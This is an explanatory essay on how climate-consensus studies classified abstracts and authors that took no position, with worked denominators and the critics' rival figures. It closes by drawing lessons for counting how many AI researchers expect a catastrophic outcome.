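# How climate consensus studies treated papers and scientists with no stated position, and what that means for counts of AI researchers on catastrophic risk

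## What a count of expert agreement measures, and the ways an expert can be silent

Studies of scientific agreement count how many experts, or how many of their papers, accept a given claim. The best-known studies concern climate change and were meant to show the public how widely scientists agree that people are warming the planet. More recent surveys have asked artificial intelligence researchers how likely their technology is to wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power. In both fields, a large share of the experts have not stated a position on the claim, and anyone counting agreement has to decide how to classify them.

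That decision can change the result a lot. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) collected 11,944 abstracts of scientific papers. They found that 97 per cent of the abstracts with a position on the cause of warming endorsed human causation, and that these endorsements made up 33 per cent of the whole set. In *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’*, the critics Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015) re-examined the same abstracts and put agreement at 0.3 per cent.

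The three figures measure different things. The 97 percent and 33 percent figures both use Cook and colleagues' classification of the abstracts, but divide the endorsements by different totals. The 0.3 percent figure uses the same total as the 33 percent figure but measures support for a different claim, because the critics accepted only abstracts whose authors stated outright that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950.

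### The parts of a count

Any figure for expert agreement depends on a claim, a population, a unit, a sorting rule and a denominator. People who quote the figure tend to leave out one or more of these. A tweet in President Obama's name stated that 97 per cent of scientists agreed that climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". Monckton, one of the critics, objected in *The 0.3% “Consensus”* that Cook and colleagues had never looked at whether anyone thought it dangerous. He was right about that, since their criteria dealt only with the cause. Survey methodologists call this general fault specification error, meaning that the concept a question measures differs from the one it should measure.

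The tweet also presented a percentage of papers as a percentage of scientists. Cook and colleagues calculated percentages for both the papers and their 29,083 authors. Counting papers gives more weight to prolific authors. If authors are counted instead, one paper with ten authors can add ten people to the endorsing group, including some who didn't help write the sentence that got the paper classified as an endorsement.

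The population is the set of papers or people eligible to be counted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Appendix D3-A*, a guide to calculating response rates, gives the example of an empty house, which may belong in a survey of housing but not in a survey of income. Cook and colleagues drew their population from a database search for "global warming" or "global climate change". A search for just "climate change" over the same years would have returned 43,548 papers. Either search returns many papers to which the cause of warming is irrelevant, such as one on measuring polar ice by radar. Much of the dispute over whether the figure should be 97 or 33 percent is about whether to exclude such a paper, like the empty house, or count it like a household that didn't answer.

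The largest surveys of AI researchers belong to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the population was people who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. This definition excludes engineers who build large systems but don't publish, and includes many researchers whose work has no bearing on catastrophe.

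A rule then sorts each unit as for the claim, against it, or neither. Experts may do the sorting themselves, by ticking a box or signing a letter, or someone else may do it. Cook and colleagues, for example, had volunteers place each abstract on a scale with a no-position group in the middle.

The measured level of agreement depends on how a study counts experts who give no view. Suppose that, of 100 experts, 20 endorse a claim, 5 reject it and 75 give no view. Dividing the endorsements by the 25 who took a side gives a stated-position share of 80 per cent. Dividing them by all 100 gives a whole-sample share of 20 per cent. Counting everyone except the 5 who reject the claim gives a non-rejection share of 95 per cent. If each of the 75 holds an opinion, the last two figures are also the bounds on true agreement, which is 20 per cent if all the silent experts disagree and 95 per cent if they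 all agree.

Pollsters have long faced a version of this problem when calculating response rates. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the rulebook of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives six definitions of a response rate without endorsing any one of them. They run from the lowest result to the highest, depending on how they treat partial interviews and people who may not have been eligible. AAPOR asks surveyors to put every sampled case into exactly one of four categories (interviewed, eligible but not interviewed, of unknown eligibility, not eligible) and to publish the totals, so that readers can recalculate the rate with a different denominator.

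### Five kinds of silence

A no-position response is any paper, survey answer or person that gives no view on the claim. The label is convenient but can mislead, because it covers situations that have very little in common.

The radar paper does not address the claim. Its authors had no reason to discuss why the planet is warming, and their abstract would have left this out whatever they believed. By contrast, an abstract that calls the extent of human-induced warming "inconclusive" addresses the claim and expresses doubt. Cook and colleagues put such abstracts in a separate category.

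In a survey, someone has at least asked the experts, but some of those invited may never reply. A glossary in the *Web material accompanying The International Handbook of Survey Methodology* calls this unit non-response, the failure to get any data from a selected member of the sample. The silence may have little to do with the claim. Grace and colleagues deliberately kept their invitation emails vague about the survey's content, so a researcher who deleted the message was mostly turning down a questionnaire, and only very indirectly a question about extinction. Others may never have seen the message. When a survey uses a list of names, AAPOR treats undeliverable mail as a problem of locating the person, who may still belong to the population.

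Respondents can also start the survey but skip a question, which is called item non-response. A researcher might estimate when machines will be able to write a good paper in her field, then leave the question about human extinction blank. Before interpreting the blank, an analyst has to check that she was shown the question. Grace and colleagues kept their survey short by giving each participant only one of three extinction questions, chosen at random, so everyone's data have gaps that reveal nothing about their views. The same team later removed non-numerical replies to numerical questions unless the meaning was plain, so a respondent who typed a sentence of doubt instead of a percentage could have looked like someone who left the question blank.

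"Don't know" is a different response from a blank, because the person has read the question and reported something about their own mind. The survey's designer decides whether to offer that option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, report that the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, offers no "don't know" on attitude questions in its self-administered questionnaires, though people may skip them. The same person could therefore answer "don't know" in one survey and skip the question in another. They could also give an opinion because "don't know" isn't offered. Elkjær and Wlezien reprint a message from a respondent who had answered "don't know" about the federal estate tax, then met the question again a few pages later without that option. The respondent asked them to treat the second answer, which an ordinary tally would have counted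 like any other, as "forced and therefore invalid".

Many experts have never spoken in public about the claim. This remaining kind of silence is the hardest to see, because there is no form with a blank answer. Suppose a specialist in image compression has never been contacted for a survey, and her name is on neither of the two widely signed open letters about AI safety from 2023. She may have read both letters and disagreed, agreed but not cared to sign, or never come across them.

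### Having no view, and not stating one

An expert who is silent in any of these ways may or may not have an opinion. The philosopher Jane Friedman describes suspended judgment, the state between belief and disbelief, as the "I don't know" or "I can't say" option. In *Suspended Judgment* she argues that it is an attitude in its own right and cannot be reduced to the absence of belief. A roboticist who has never thought about extinction believes neither that AI will cause it nor that it won't. A colleague who has followed the arguments for years and cannot decide also believes neither, but only the colleague has suspended judgment. A third researcher may have a firm opinion and not state it.

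The three researchers can look identical from the outside, but they should be counted differently. The convinced researcher belongs with the endorsers or the rejecters, if anyone could find out which. The undecided one is an expert who does not endorse the claim, so there is a good case for including him in the denominator. There is a fair argument for leaving the roboticist out of it.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether people who say "don't know" have preferences they aren't stating. One view, which Elkjær and Wlezien trace to the political scientist Jon Krosnick, is that people who do have preferences say "don't know" to avoid the work of forming an answer. The other is that people who say it mostly don't know. Elkjær and Wlezien expect real ignorance to matter most on subjects where people have little information, and evasion to matter most on familiar issues.

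The difference also affects the arithmetic. The *Handbook* glossary defines non-response bias as the expected rate of non-response multiplied by the difference between the average among people who respond and the average among people who don't. Suppose that 80 in every 100 experts stay silent, that 90 per cent of the speakers endorse a claim, and that 60 per cent of the silent would endorse it if asked. The bias is 0.8 × (90 − 60), or 24 points, so the stated-position share is 90 per cent when the true figure is 66. If silence were unrelated to opinion, the two averages would be equal and leaving out the silent experts would cause no bias, however many there were. But the formula works only if every silent expert already has a view. The roboticist has none, so following up with her can't recover one, and if the questionnaire prompts her to form one, the survey has measured a view that didn't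 exist before.

Both sides of the climate dispute made an assumption about abstracts that stated no position. Cook and colleagues expected most abstracts to be silent, reasoning that scientists write about open questions and pass over what everyone in the field accepts. Monckton called it unscientific to assume that most scientists "believe what they have neither said nor written". That is a reasonable rule of evidence, but it equally rules out counting silent scientists as doubters. Monckton partly concedes this when he allows that more than 0.3 per cent of climate scientists may think humans caused at least half of the warming. Taken strictly, his 0.3 per cent is a count of explicit statements, and the abstracts alone cannot show what the other authors thought.

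### Two claims, one of which needs a threshold

The weak claim about warming is that human activity is a cause of recent warming, and the strong claim is that it is the main cause, responsible for more than half. Plenty of self-described sceptics accept the weak claim, which a person can do while rejecting the strong one. Skeptical Science, the website whose volunteers rated the abstracts for Cook and colleagues, quotes several who say that they too belong in the 97 per cent. One of them, David Kreutzer of a conservative American think tank, told CNN that everyone agrees some of the warming "is due to man".

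Whether authors count as silent depends on the claim being tested. Authors who write only that greenhouse gas emissions contribute to climate change have taken a position on the weak claim but not on the strong one. Most of the gap between 33 per cent and 0.3 per cent comes from abstracts that pass the looser test but do not state the stricter claim outright. Monckton quotes his co-author William Briggs complaining that Cook and colleagues used three definitions of consensus interchangeably. Whatever the merits of the 0.3 per cent figure, readers of any such figure have to check which definition it uses.

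The claim about AI is that advanced systems carry a substantial chance of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Even the outcome needs a definition before anyone counts how many experts agree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, notes that experts who give a probability of "doom" often leave out the time frame, and that some mean extinction while others mean permanent disempowerment. Grace and colleagues defined the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They wrote three versions of the question: one about future AI advances in general, one about humans failing to control advanced AI, and one with a 100-year limit.

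All three ask for a probability, so an analyst who wants to count researchers for and against has to choose a threshold. Grace and colleagues report their results at two, 5 per cent and 10 per cent. A respondent who answers 7 per cent counts as worried at the first and unworried at the second. Because people like round numbers, it may even matter whether the rule is "at least 10 per cent" or "more than 10 per cent". The answer format can also make responses hard to classify. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, adapted the ESPAI question but had people choose a range instead of typing a number, so an analyst can't tell whether someone who ticked 40 to 60 is above or below 50 per cent.

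The strong claim about warming also has a threshold, but "more than half" there refers to an amount of warming. In the AI case the threshold applies to the respondent's own confidence, which changes how respondents are classified. An answer of 1 per cent is not obviously a rejection, since some people would call a 1 per cent chance of extinction substantial. A respondent who answers 50 per cent is about as undecided as possible about whether the catastrophe will happen, yet she counts as a clear yes at either of the thresholds Grace and colleagues use. That is appropriate, because the claim concerns the size of the chance, but an abstract whose authors were equally undecided about the cause of warming would have been classified as uncertain.

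## How a climate paper came to be rated as having no position

In March 2012 volunteers from Skeptical Science searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for journal articles published from 1991 to 2011 on the topics "global warming" or "global climate change". They searched again in May to catch late additions and found 12,465 papers in total. Cook and colleagues then removed 186 that were not peer-reviewed, 288 that were unrelated to climate and 47 that had no abstract, which left 11,944.

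The test for whether a paper was related to climate was loose. Raters sorted every paper by type of research, and "not climate-related" meant social science, education and studies of what people think about the climate. A paper on marine predators or ancient pollen passed, as did the radar paper. The filter was meant to remove those disciplines, so it kept papers to which the cause of warming was irrelevant.

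### Two readers and seven levels

A website assigned abstracts to raters at random and showed only the title and abstract, hiding the authors' names and affiliations, the journal and the date. Two people rated each abstract, neither knowing who the other was. Twenty-four volunteers took part, but twelve of them did 97 per cent of the ratings, about 1,900 each. Climate Audit's *Cook’s Fake Ethics Approval* (2014), a post on a blog critical of the project, attributes 54 per cent of the ratings to co-authors of the paper, including Cook, and another 34 per cent to people thanked in its acknowledgements.

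The raters used written criteria for seven levels of endorsement, with a sample phrase for nearly every level. The team later split the middle level in two.

| Level | Criterion | From the sample phrase | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit endorsement, quantified | States that humans are the primary cause of recent warming | "caused mainly by increasing greenhouse gas concentration" | 64 |
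| 2. Explicit endorsement, not quantified | States that humans are causing warming, or treats this as known | greenhouse gases "contribute to global climate change" | 922 |
| 3. Implicit endorsement | Implies that humans are causing warming | "carbon sequestration in soil is important for mitigating global climate change" | 2,910 |
| 4a. No position | Does not address or mention the cause | none given | 7,930 (estimate) |
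| 4b. Uncertain | Describes the human role as uncertain or undefined | "the extent of human-induced global warming is inconclusive" | 40 (estimate) |
| 5. Implicit rejection | Implies that humans have had a minimal impact | warming that "could plausibly result from natural causes" | 54 |
| 6. Explicit rejection, not quantified | Minimises or rejects the human role | "little support for the catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect" | 15 |
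| 7. Explicit rejection, quantified | States that humans cause less than half of the warming | a human contribution "negligible in comparison with other sources" | 9 |

Three in four endorsements are at level 3, where the rater had to infer the authors' position. The soil abstract qualifies because storing carbon can only mitigate climate change if carbon emissions are driving it. Other hints were not enough. According to a Skeptical Science post about the project, an abstract written on the assumption that warming will continue was still rated as having no position if it contained no language about the cause, even though that assumption makes little sense unless humans are the cause. The number of abstracts with no position therefore depended on where the raters drew the line between a hint and a statement, and they often disagreed about where to draw it.

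### Settling the disagreements

At first the two raters disagreed on the level of endorsement for 33 per cent of abstracts. They could then compare their reasons through the website, still anonymously, and change their ratings. This reduced disagreement to 16 per cent, and a third person decided the rest. Climate Audit counted 2,783 papers with more than two raters and found that one of the study's authors gave the final rating for 83 per cent of them.

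The economist Richard Tol criticized the study in a journal article the following year. *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) responds that the great majority of disagreements between raters were between endorsement and no position, and that very few involved rejection. The formal response, *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014), adds that settling the disagreements removed 281 abstracts from the endorsements and 32 from the rejections. Those 313 abstracts can only have moved to the middle level, so when raters argued a case out, they tended to decide that the abstract took no position.

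The standard for rating an abstract as having no position also seems to have shifted during the project. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, found that the average rating across 500 consecutively rated abstracts fell outside the range expected from chance about 24 per cent of the time, when 5 per cent would be normal. Cook and colleagues answered that the rate of endorsement among abstracts with a position showed no such drift, and that nearly all the movement came from changes in the fraction rated no position. That is a good defence of the 97 per cent figure but a poor one of the finding that 66 per cent of abstracts had no position. The website distributed abstracts at random, so the true proportion with no position should have stayed about the same throughout. Either the raters' standards changed, or stricter and looser raters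 were active at different times.

A check on individual raters could have distinguished between those explanations. Tol's later *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* points out that the study omits tests for systematic differences between raters. He had also objected that the raters were not independent, since they had discussed abstracts on a private forum. Cook and colleagues replied that the discussions took place during training and covered only a few examples, and that critics had taken stolen correspondence out of context. They did not identify the raters because they had promised them anonymity.

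### The 40 uncertain abstracts

For most of the project, abstracts that called the human role inconclusive were rated level 4, along with those that never mentioned the cause of warming. After the final ratings were complete, Cook and colleagues re-read a random 1,000 of the no-position abstracts to identify the ones that expressed uncertainty about the cause.

Cook and colleagues re-read 1,000 of the 7,970 abstracts rated level 4 and, according to Tol, found five undecided papers. Scaling that up to all 7,970 gives 40. The 2013 paper lists those 40 beside the counts from actual ratings, and its main text describes the re-reading but not the scaling. In their reply to Tol, Cook and colleagues do call them "an estimated 40 'undecided' papers". Nobody has re-read the remaining 6,970 abstracts to identify the other 35.

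Tol complained that, without a published protocol, readers could not know whether the uncertain category was an afterthought. It seems to have been added late, because an earlier poster by Cook and colleagues presents the same 11,944 abstracts with no uncertain category and 7,970 in the no-position group. The poster reports that 98.2 per cent of abstracts with a position endorsed the consensus, but its own counts give 98.0 per cent.

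The team counted uncertainty as a position, so adding the 40 abstracts to the denominator lowered its headline figure to 97.1 per cent. The estimate of 40 rests on only five abstracts, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 93, which would put the headline figure between 97.7 and 95.8 per cent. The estimate is too rough to show how many climate papers express doubt, but no likely error in it would change the overall finding.

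### The same papers under a different rule

The historian Naomi Oreskes published the first widely known count of this kind in the journal *Science* in December 2004. She examined 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 and sorted them largely by subject. She counted 75 per cent as explicitly or implicitly accepting the consensus, because they endorsed it outright, evaluated the impacts of climate change or proposed ways to mitigate it. The other 25 per cent dealt with methods or past climates, and she counted those as taking no position. None rejected the consensus. Oreskes admitted that some of the authors might believe current climate change was natural, but none of their papers argued that it was.

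Her essay originally gave the search term as "climate change". An erratum in *Science*, *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005), changed this to "global climate change", which returns far fewer papers. It is also one of the two phrases that Cook and colleagues used, so they could pick out almost the same set from their own data. They found 932 matching papers for the same years, excluded 38 and had ratings for 894. Like Oreskes, they found no rejections. But they rated only 28 per cent as endorsements and 72 per cent as having no position, because an impact or mitigation paper had to contain some language about the cause before it counted. (When authors rated 71 of these papers themselves, endorsement came out at 69 per cent, much nearer to Oreskes's figure.)

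The rule makes as much difference in the full set of 11,944 abstracts. Tol sorts them by subject and finds that 5,999 of the 7,970 at level 4 concern impacts or mitigation. If those count as endorsements, as Oreskes would have counted them, the share with no position falls to 17 per cent and the share of endorsements rises from 33 to 83 per cent. Tol prefers the opposite rule, which treats papers on impacts and mitigation as neutral whatever their abstracts say about the cause. He calculates that 93 per cent of the papers would then take no position.

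Klaus-Martin Schulte, a surgeon at King's College Hospital in London, wrote that he did his own count because media reports on climate change were distressing his patients. In *Scientific Consensus on Climate Change?* (2008), he repeated Oreskes's search for papers published from January 2004 to mid-February 2007 and reviewed 539 of them. He judged that 244 (45 per cent) endorsed the consensus, 38 of them explicitly, and that 31 rejected it, six of them explicitly. That leaves 264 (49 per cent) with no position.

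Oreskes had counted impact and mitigation papers as endorsements because of their subject, so a reader who uses any stricter test will find fewer endorsements even if no scientist has changed their mind. The fall from 75 to 45 per cent therefore cannot support Schulte's claim of "a significant movement of scientific opinion" away from the consensus. Skeptical Science, answering an early version of Schulte's count, suggested that the neutral group was large because researchers had moved on from the cause of warming to its details and effects. The number of neutral papers fits that explanation as well as it fits Schulte's.

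The papers Schulte counted as rejections are a more serious challenge to Oreskes, who had found none. But the six he discusses as outright rejections include a survey of how Americans perceive the risks of global warming and a paper on the difficulty of measuring how much carbon land ecosystems absorb. Cook and colleagues rated 529 papers from nearly the same period and found no explicit rejections. They couldn't explain why their number of papers differed from Schulte's, because he had not described his method exactly.

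### Papers published since 2012

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, used the same scale on newer papers. They added plain "climate change" to the search terms and found 88,125 English-language articles from 2012 to November 2020. They drew a random sample of 3,000, and Lynas rated all the abstracts without seeing the authors, dates or journals.

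He placed 2,104 of the 3,000 papers in the no-position group. The team then excluded 282 papers as not climate-related, including 235 from that group. The remaining 2,718 consisted of 845 endorsements, 1,869 papers with no position and 4 rejections. Counting the papers with no position as part of the consensus gives 99.85 per cent agreement, which is the share of papers that did not reject it. Leaving them out gives 99.53 per cent, the share of endorsements among papers that stated a position. The two figures are close because there were only four rejections. Endorsements made up only 31 per cent of all 2,718 papers, about the same share as in the earlier study.

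The overall proportion of papers with no stated position is also about the same in both studies, at 69 per cent and 67 per cent, but it differs within particular subjects.

| Subject | No position, Cook and colleagues | No position, Lynas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts | 78% (4,528 of 5,780) | 75% (915 of 1,221) |
| Mitigation | 43% (1,471 of 3,386) | 16% (60 of 386) |
| Methods | 68% (1,359 of 1,993) | 79% (790 of 999) |
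| Past climates | 78% (612 of 785) | 94% (101 of 108) |

In the sample rated by Lynas and colleagues, 17 per cent of impact papers are explicit endorsements, compared with 6 per cent in the earlier sample. Scientists may have started writing their abstracts differently after 2012, but the rating also changed. Lynas and colleagues put every abstract that mentioned future emissions scenarios at level 2, reasoning that such scenarios presuppose a human influence on the climate. The written scale does not include this rule. With a single rater and no second reading, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the rater rather than the papers.

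To find sceptical papers, the team also scored all 88,125 papers on the words that best distinguished rejections in the earlier study, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and rated the 1,000 with the highest scores. Only 28 were sceptical, and 760 took no position on the cause of warming, even though they had been chosen for vocabulary typical of sceptical papers. The older, narrower search terms would have missed most of the sceptical papers they found, so they infer that the 2013 study probably missed some rejections. Their own results suggest, though, that these would have been a tiny fraction of all the papers it missed.

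### Irrelevant papers and implied endorsements

Critics of the 2013 study have complained more about the papers its search included. Tol argues that most of them are not about the cause of warming and so should have been rated neutral or left out. His example is a paper on carbon taxes. Its author presumes that emissions affect the climate, but is a tax expert whose opinion on the physics is irrelevant. The study's raters judged that 35 per cent of the abstracts on impacts and mitigation took a position, almost always an endorsement. Tol describes the result as a "vote of confidence" by climate researchers in general in the smaller group who study causes.

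Cook and colleagues respond that people who study the impacts of warming, or how to limit it, generally accept that humans are causing it. They say any blanket rule should therefore count these papers as endorsements, though they consider it more precise to rate each abstract by its wording. That is a reasonable way to find out what a paper conveys, but it doesn't answer Tol's point about expertise. An ecologist who writes "human-caused warming" in an abstract about fish may only be repeating what climatologists say.

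The objection has some force, because the less relevant papers on impacts and mitigation do push the figure up. Among the papers on methods and past climates that take a position, 92.8 per cent endorse the consensus, compared with 99.4 per cent of the impact and mitigation papers. Agreement is still strong without the impact and mitigation papers, though this result rests on 807 papers out of 11,944. Even this subset is not limited to research on causes, because "methods" is a broad category that includes the radar paper.

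Raters counted some papers as endorsements even though the study's written criteria excluded papers about people's views. A hostile blog post, *Cooking stove use, housing associations, white males, and the 97%*, lists eight papers that its author found among the endorsements in ten minutes. One is about why villagers in Bangladesh turn down improved cooking stoves, and another is a survey of what the public knows about climate change. A third is about how support for climate policy relates to the perceived agreement of scientists, and Cook and colleagues cite it to explain why they did their study. The post also quotes a rater who wrote on the forum, "I have classified many social science abstracts as mitigation".

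The post's author thinks the study should be retracted. A ten-minute search can't show how common the mistake was, but even if one endorsement in ten was a misfiled paper of this sort, removing them all would lower the stated-position share only from 97.1 to 96.7 per cent, because endorsements make up nearly all of the papers in that calculation. The mistake is better evidence of how reliably the raters judged relevance, which affects how many of the papers with no stated position should have been in the set.

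Tol also suspects that implicit endorsements "may be in the mind of the reader only". Cook and colleagues reply that the raters worked from the text of the abstracts and from defined criteria. Lynas and colleagues, who think the consensus is even stronger than 97 per cent, also call level 3 subjective and a possible source of bias. Moving every implicit rating, for or against, to the no-position group leaves 986 endorsements and 24 rejections. Endorsement among these is 97.6 per cent, hardly different from before, but the no-position group grows from 67 to 92 per cent of all abstracts.

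Cook and colleagues acknowledged that their volunteer raters could have been biased in either direction. The raters all accepted that humans are causing global warming, so they may have been too ready to see endorsement in an ambiguous abstract. They may also have been too cautious. Other researchers had described a habit among scientists of "erring on the side of least drama", and a rater with that habit would choose no position when in doubt. To check for bias, the team compared the raters' ratings with those that authors gave their own papers, and found that the authors' ratings were on average 0.6 of a level closer to endorsement. The team took this as reassurance that the raters had not inflated agreement. But the authors judged whole papers and the raters only abstracts, so a rater could read too much into an abstract and still rate it further from endorsement than the author rated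 the paper.

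## Which papers belong in the denominator

In Cook and colleagues' final count, 3,896 abstracts endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 78 rejected it, 40 called the cause uncertain and 7,930 took no position. An analyst can calculate three different endorsement shares from those counts, depending on which abstracts are in the denominator.

| Share | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
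|---|---|---|---|
| Stated-position share | 3,896 ÷ 4,014 | 97.1% | How often an abstract with a position on the cause endorses human causation |
| Whole-sample share | 3,896 ÷ 11,944 | 32.6% | How often any abstract from the search endorses it, whatever its subject |
| Non-rejection share | 11,866 ÷ 11,944 | 99.3% | How often any abstract from the search does something other than reject it |

The non-rejection share includes the 40 uncertain abstracts. Without them it falls to 99.0 per cent.

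People who quote the study usually want to know what percentage of climate scientists think that humans are warming the planet. Even if papers could stand in for people, the answer would depend on what the silent authors think. It would be 97.1 per cent if they split the same way as the authors who took a position, 32.6 per cent if they all disagree and 99.0 per cent if they all agree. Agreement would reach half of all 11,944 papers if only 26 per cent of the silent papers had authors who accept human causation, and 90 per cent if 86 per cent did. So the counts support "most" unless the silent authors are very unlike the others, but "nearly all" needs some evidence about what the silent authors think.

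One argument for leaving out papers with no stated position is that a search can easily pick up irrelevant ones. If a looser search had added another 10,000 papers like the one on measuring polar ice by radar, the whole-sample share would have dropped to 17.8 per cent and the non-rejection share would have risen to 99.6 per cent, though no scientist had changed their mind. The stated-position share would have stayed at 97.1 per cent.

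In 2014 the economist David Henderson complained on the economics blog Econlib that the study got its 97 per cent by considering only the abstracts that took a position. One reader, Daniel Kuehn, didn't see the problem. He had just published a paper on financial services that never discussed demand deposits. A survey of papers about demand deposits would have put him in the silent group, which "hardly means I'm not in the consensus". Another reader asked whether the headline would still hold if only 3 per cent of papers had stated an opinion. It could, since 97 per cent of those roughly 358 papers could still have endorsed the consensus. But true agreement across all the papers could then have been anywhere from 3 per cent to nearly 100. A third reader suspected that researchers with doubts might choose topics that let them avoid the question, in which case doubters would have written a larger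 share of the silent papers than of the rest.

Henderson accepted Kuehn's point that a paper's silence was not a reason to deny a consensus, but he still thought readers should know about "a huge percent that did not address the issue". He seems right. The 2013 paper reports in its abstract that 66 per cent of papers took no position, just before the 97 per cent figure. Most people who repeated the result left out the 66 per cent.

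### The two changes behind the 0.3 per cent

Legates, Soon, Briggs and Monckton went beyond asking for disclosure and kept the papers with no stated position in the denominator. In a statement that Monckton reproduced, Briggs called it "unacceptable" to exclude about 8,000 of the 12,000 papers because they had expressed no opinion. The four critics also counted only explicit statements that humans had caused most of the warming. In *0.3% consensus, not 97.1%*, a manuscript version of the critique, Monckton argues that a hypothesis has to be precise enough to test, and that "humans are causing global warming" specifies neither an amount nor a period. The introduction to the 2013 study itself uses the stricter claim, describing the consensus as the view that human activity is "very likely causing most of the current" warming.

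Only level 1 of the rating scale requires an abstract to say that, and the critics accepted 41 of the 64 abstracts there. Dividing 41 by 11,944 gives 0.34 per cent, so the published figure is arithmetically correct. The stricter claim and the larger denominator have very different effects on the figure.

| What counts as agreement | Share of the 4,014 with a position | Share of all 11,944 |
|---|---|---|
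| Any endorsement, levels 1 to 3 (3,896) | 97.1% | 32.6% |
| Level 1 as the volunteers rated it (64) | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Level 1 as the critics accepted it (41) | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The stricter claim explains much more of the gap between 97 and 0.3 per cent than the papers with no stated position do. Including those papers while keeping the looser claim divides the result by three, to 32.6 per cent. If they are left out and only the claim changes, the result is divided by 95, to 1.0 per cent, a figure that Monckton gives alongside the 0.3.

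How 64 became 41 is less clear. Monckton writes that on inspection 23 of the abstracts did not endorse the quantified claim, and refers to an annex that lists the other 41. A reader commenting on Skeptical Science's *The 97% consensus on human-caused global warming is a robust result* tried to work backwards from the published data and concluded that the critics must have dropped every level 1 paper about impacts or mitigation. If he was right, they excluded papers for their subject rather than their wording, which would be a third change to the method. Including all 64 would make little difference to the result, since they make up only 0.5 per cent.

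Monckton also compares Oreskes's 75 per cent, Schulte's 45 per cent and his own figure, and suggests that the consensus may have dwindled. He allows that the earlier counts may instead differ because they had not separated quantified from unquantified agreement. That is enough to explain the difference, because explicit endorsements, the closest these counts come to a common rule, made up 7 per cent of Schulte's papers and 8 per cent of the volunteers'.

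### "A cause" and "the main cause"

The 0.3 per cent appeared in the last article of an exchange in *Science & Education*. Earlier in the exchange, Bedford and Cook (2013) had described the 97 per cent as endorsement of the view that the Earth is warming and "human emissions of greenhouse gases are the main cause". The economist David Friedman compared that sentence with the study, whose 97.1 per cent includes abstracts at levels 2 and 3, which need not say how much of the warming is due to humans. He called the sentence "a deliberate lie" because Cook was an author of both papers and, he argued, must have known this. Henderson repeated the charge in his post on Econlib, though he was a little less certain that Cook had lied.

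Cook replied in the comments there that David Friedman had quoted him out of context by cutting the start of the sentence, "Of the 4,014 abstracts that expressed a position". Those words address one of Henderson's complaints, that Bedford and Cook should mention that the percentage applied only to abstracts with a position. They don't address David Friedman's objection, which was to the claim rather than the denominator. Henderson pointed this out and offered a corrected sentence in which emissions were "one of the causes".

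The climate researcher Mike Hulme had made the same objection more politely. He noted that the paper set out to measure agreement that humans cause most of the warming, but then rated abstracts on whether humans cause warming at all. He called these "two entirely different judgements" in a remark that a commenter quoted under an essay by Dana Nuccitelli, another author of the study.

The objection is sound, and the ratings cannot support the sentence in Bedford and Cook. The accusation of lying is much weaker. Nuccitelli has since written that, unless a paper says otherwise, if it endorses human-caused warming it can safely be counted as endorsing the mainstream view that humans caused most of the warming. If Cook made the same assumption, he believed what he wrote.

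A few days later, in a second post on Econlib, Henderson calculated a replacement figure from a count by one of his readers, the environmental engineer Mark Bahner. He divided the 64 level 1 papers by 3,974, treating every paper in the middle level as stating no position, and got 1.6 per cent. Bahner objected to this use of his numbers. He thought the study was junk but pointed to surveys in which well over half of climate scientists said that humans had caused most of the warming. David Friedman added that his own claim was only about what the study had shown, not about how many scientists believe this.

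The 1.6 per cent figure divides 64 papers by the 3,974 that took a position on whether humans are a cause of warming, but most of those took none on the strong claim, that humans are the main cause. Another reader proposed comparing the 64 only with the 78 rejections, since a paper that minimises the human role can hardly regard it as the main cause. That gives 45 per cent, not the 48.5 he reported after adding the papers up wrongly. His comparison is still uneven, because it counts endorsing papers only if they state the human share explicitly, but includes 54 papers that reject by implication. If both sides have to be explicit about the amount, the comparison is between the 64 papers at level 1 and the nine at level 7, which say that humans caused less than half. The stated-position share for the strong claim is then 88 per cent, or 82 if only the critics' 41 count, though both figures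 rest on very few papers.

Scientists' ratings of their own papers gave the study better data on this point. Of those papers, 237 quantified the human contribution. Nuccitelli reports in *An accurately informed public is necessary for climate policy* that 96 per cent of these named humans as the primary cause of warming since 1950. That is about 228 papers against nine. The ratings are direct evidence about the strong claim and apply the same rule to both sides, but they cover only authors who chose to reply.

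The self-ratings also show that the critics' result depends heavily on using abstracts rather than full papers. Only 73 of the 11,944 abstracts (0.6 per cent) stated explicitly whether humans caused more or less than half of the warming, compared with 11 per cent of the 2,142 papers that their authors rated in full. Applying Monckton's strict rule to those papers, with every silent one left in the denominator, gives about 11 per cent agreement instead of 0.3 per cent.

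### Counting only the rejections

James Powell, a geologist and writer, thought the 97 per cent figure was too low. He searched for papers from 2013 and 2014, adding "climate change" to the earlier search terms, and looked only for explicit rejections. Powell's *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous* (2015) reports that four of 69,406 authors rejected human-caused warming, and puts the consensus above 99.99 per cent. Those four wrote five of the 24,210 papers, so the consensus is 99.98 per cent when measured by papers.

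Like the 2013 team, Powell expects authors not to state what everyone in their field accepts. He adds that an author with evidence against the accepted theory has every reason to mention it, because the discovery could make a career. If he is right, the absence of a rejection is some evidence that the author accepts the theory. Powell also found that the no-position group included six papers by James Hansen, one of the best-known scientists to have warned about global warming. He took this as proof that the study had measured subject matter and phrasing when it should have measured what scientists accept.

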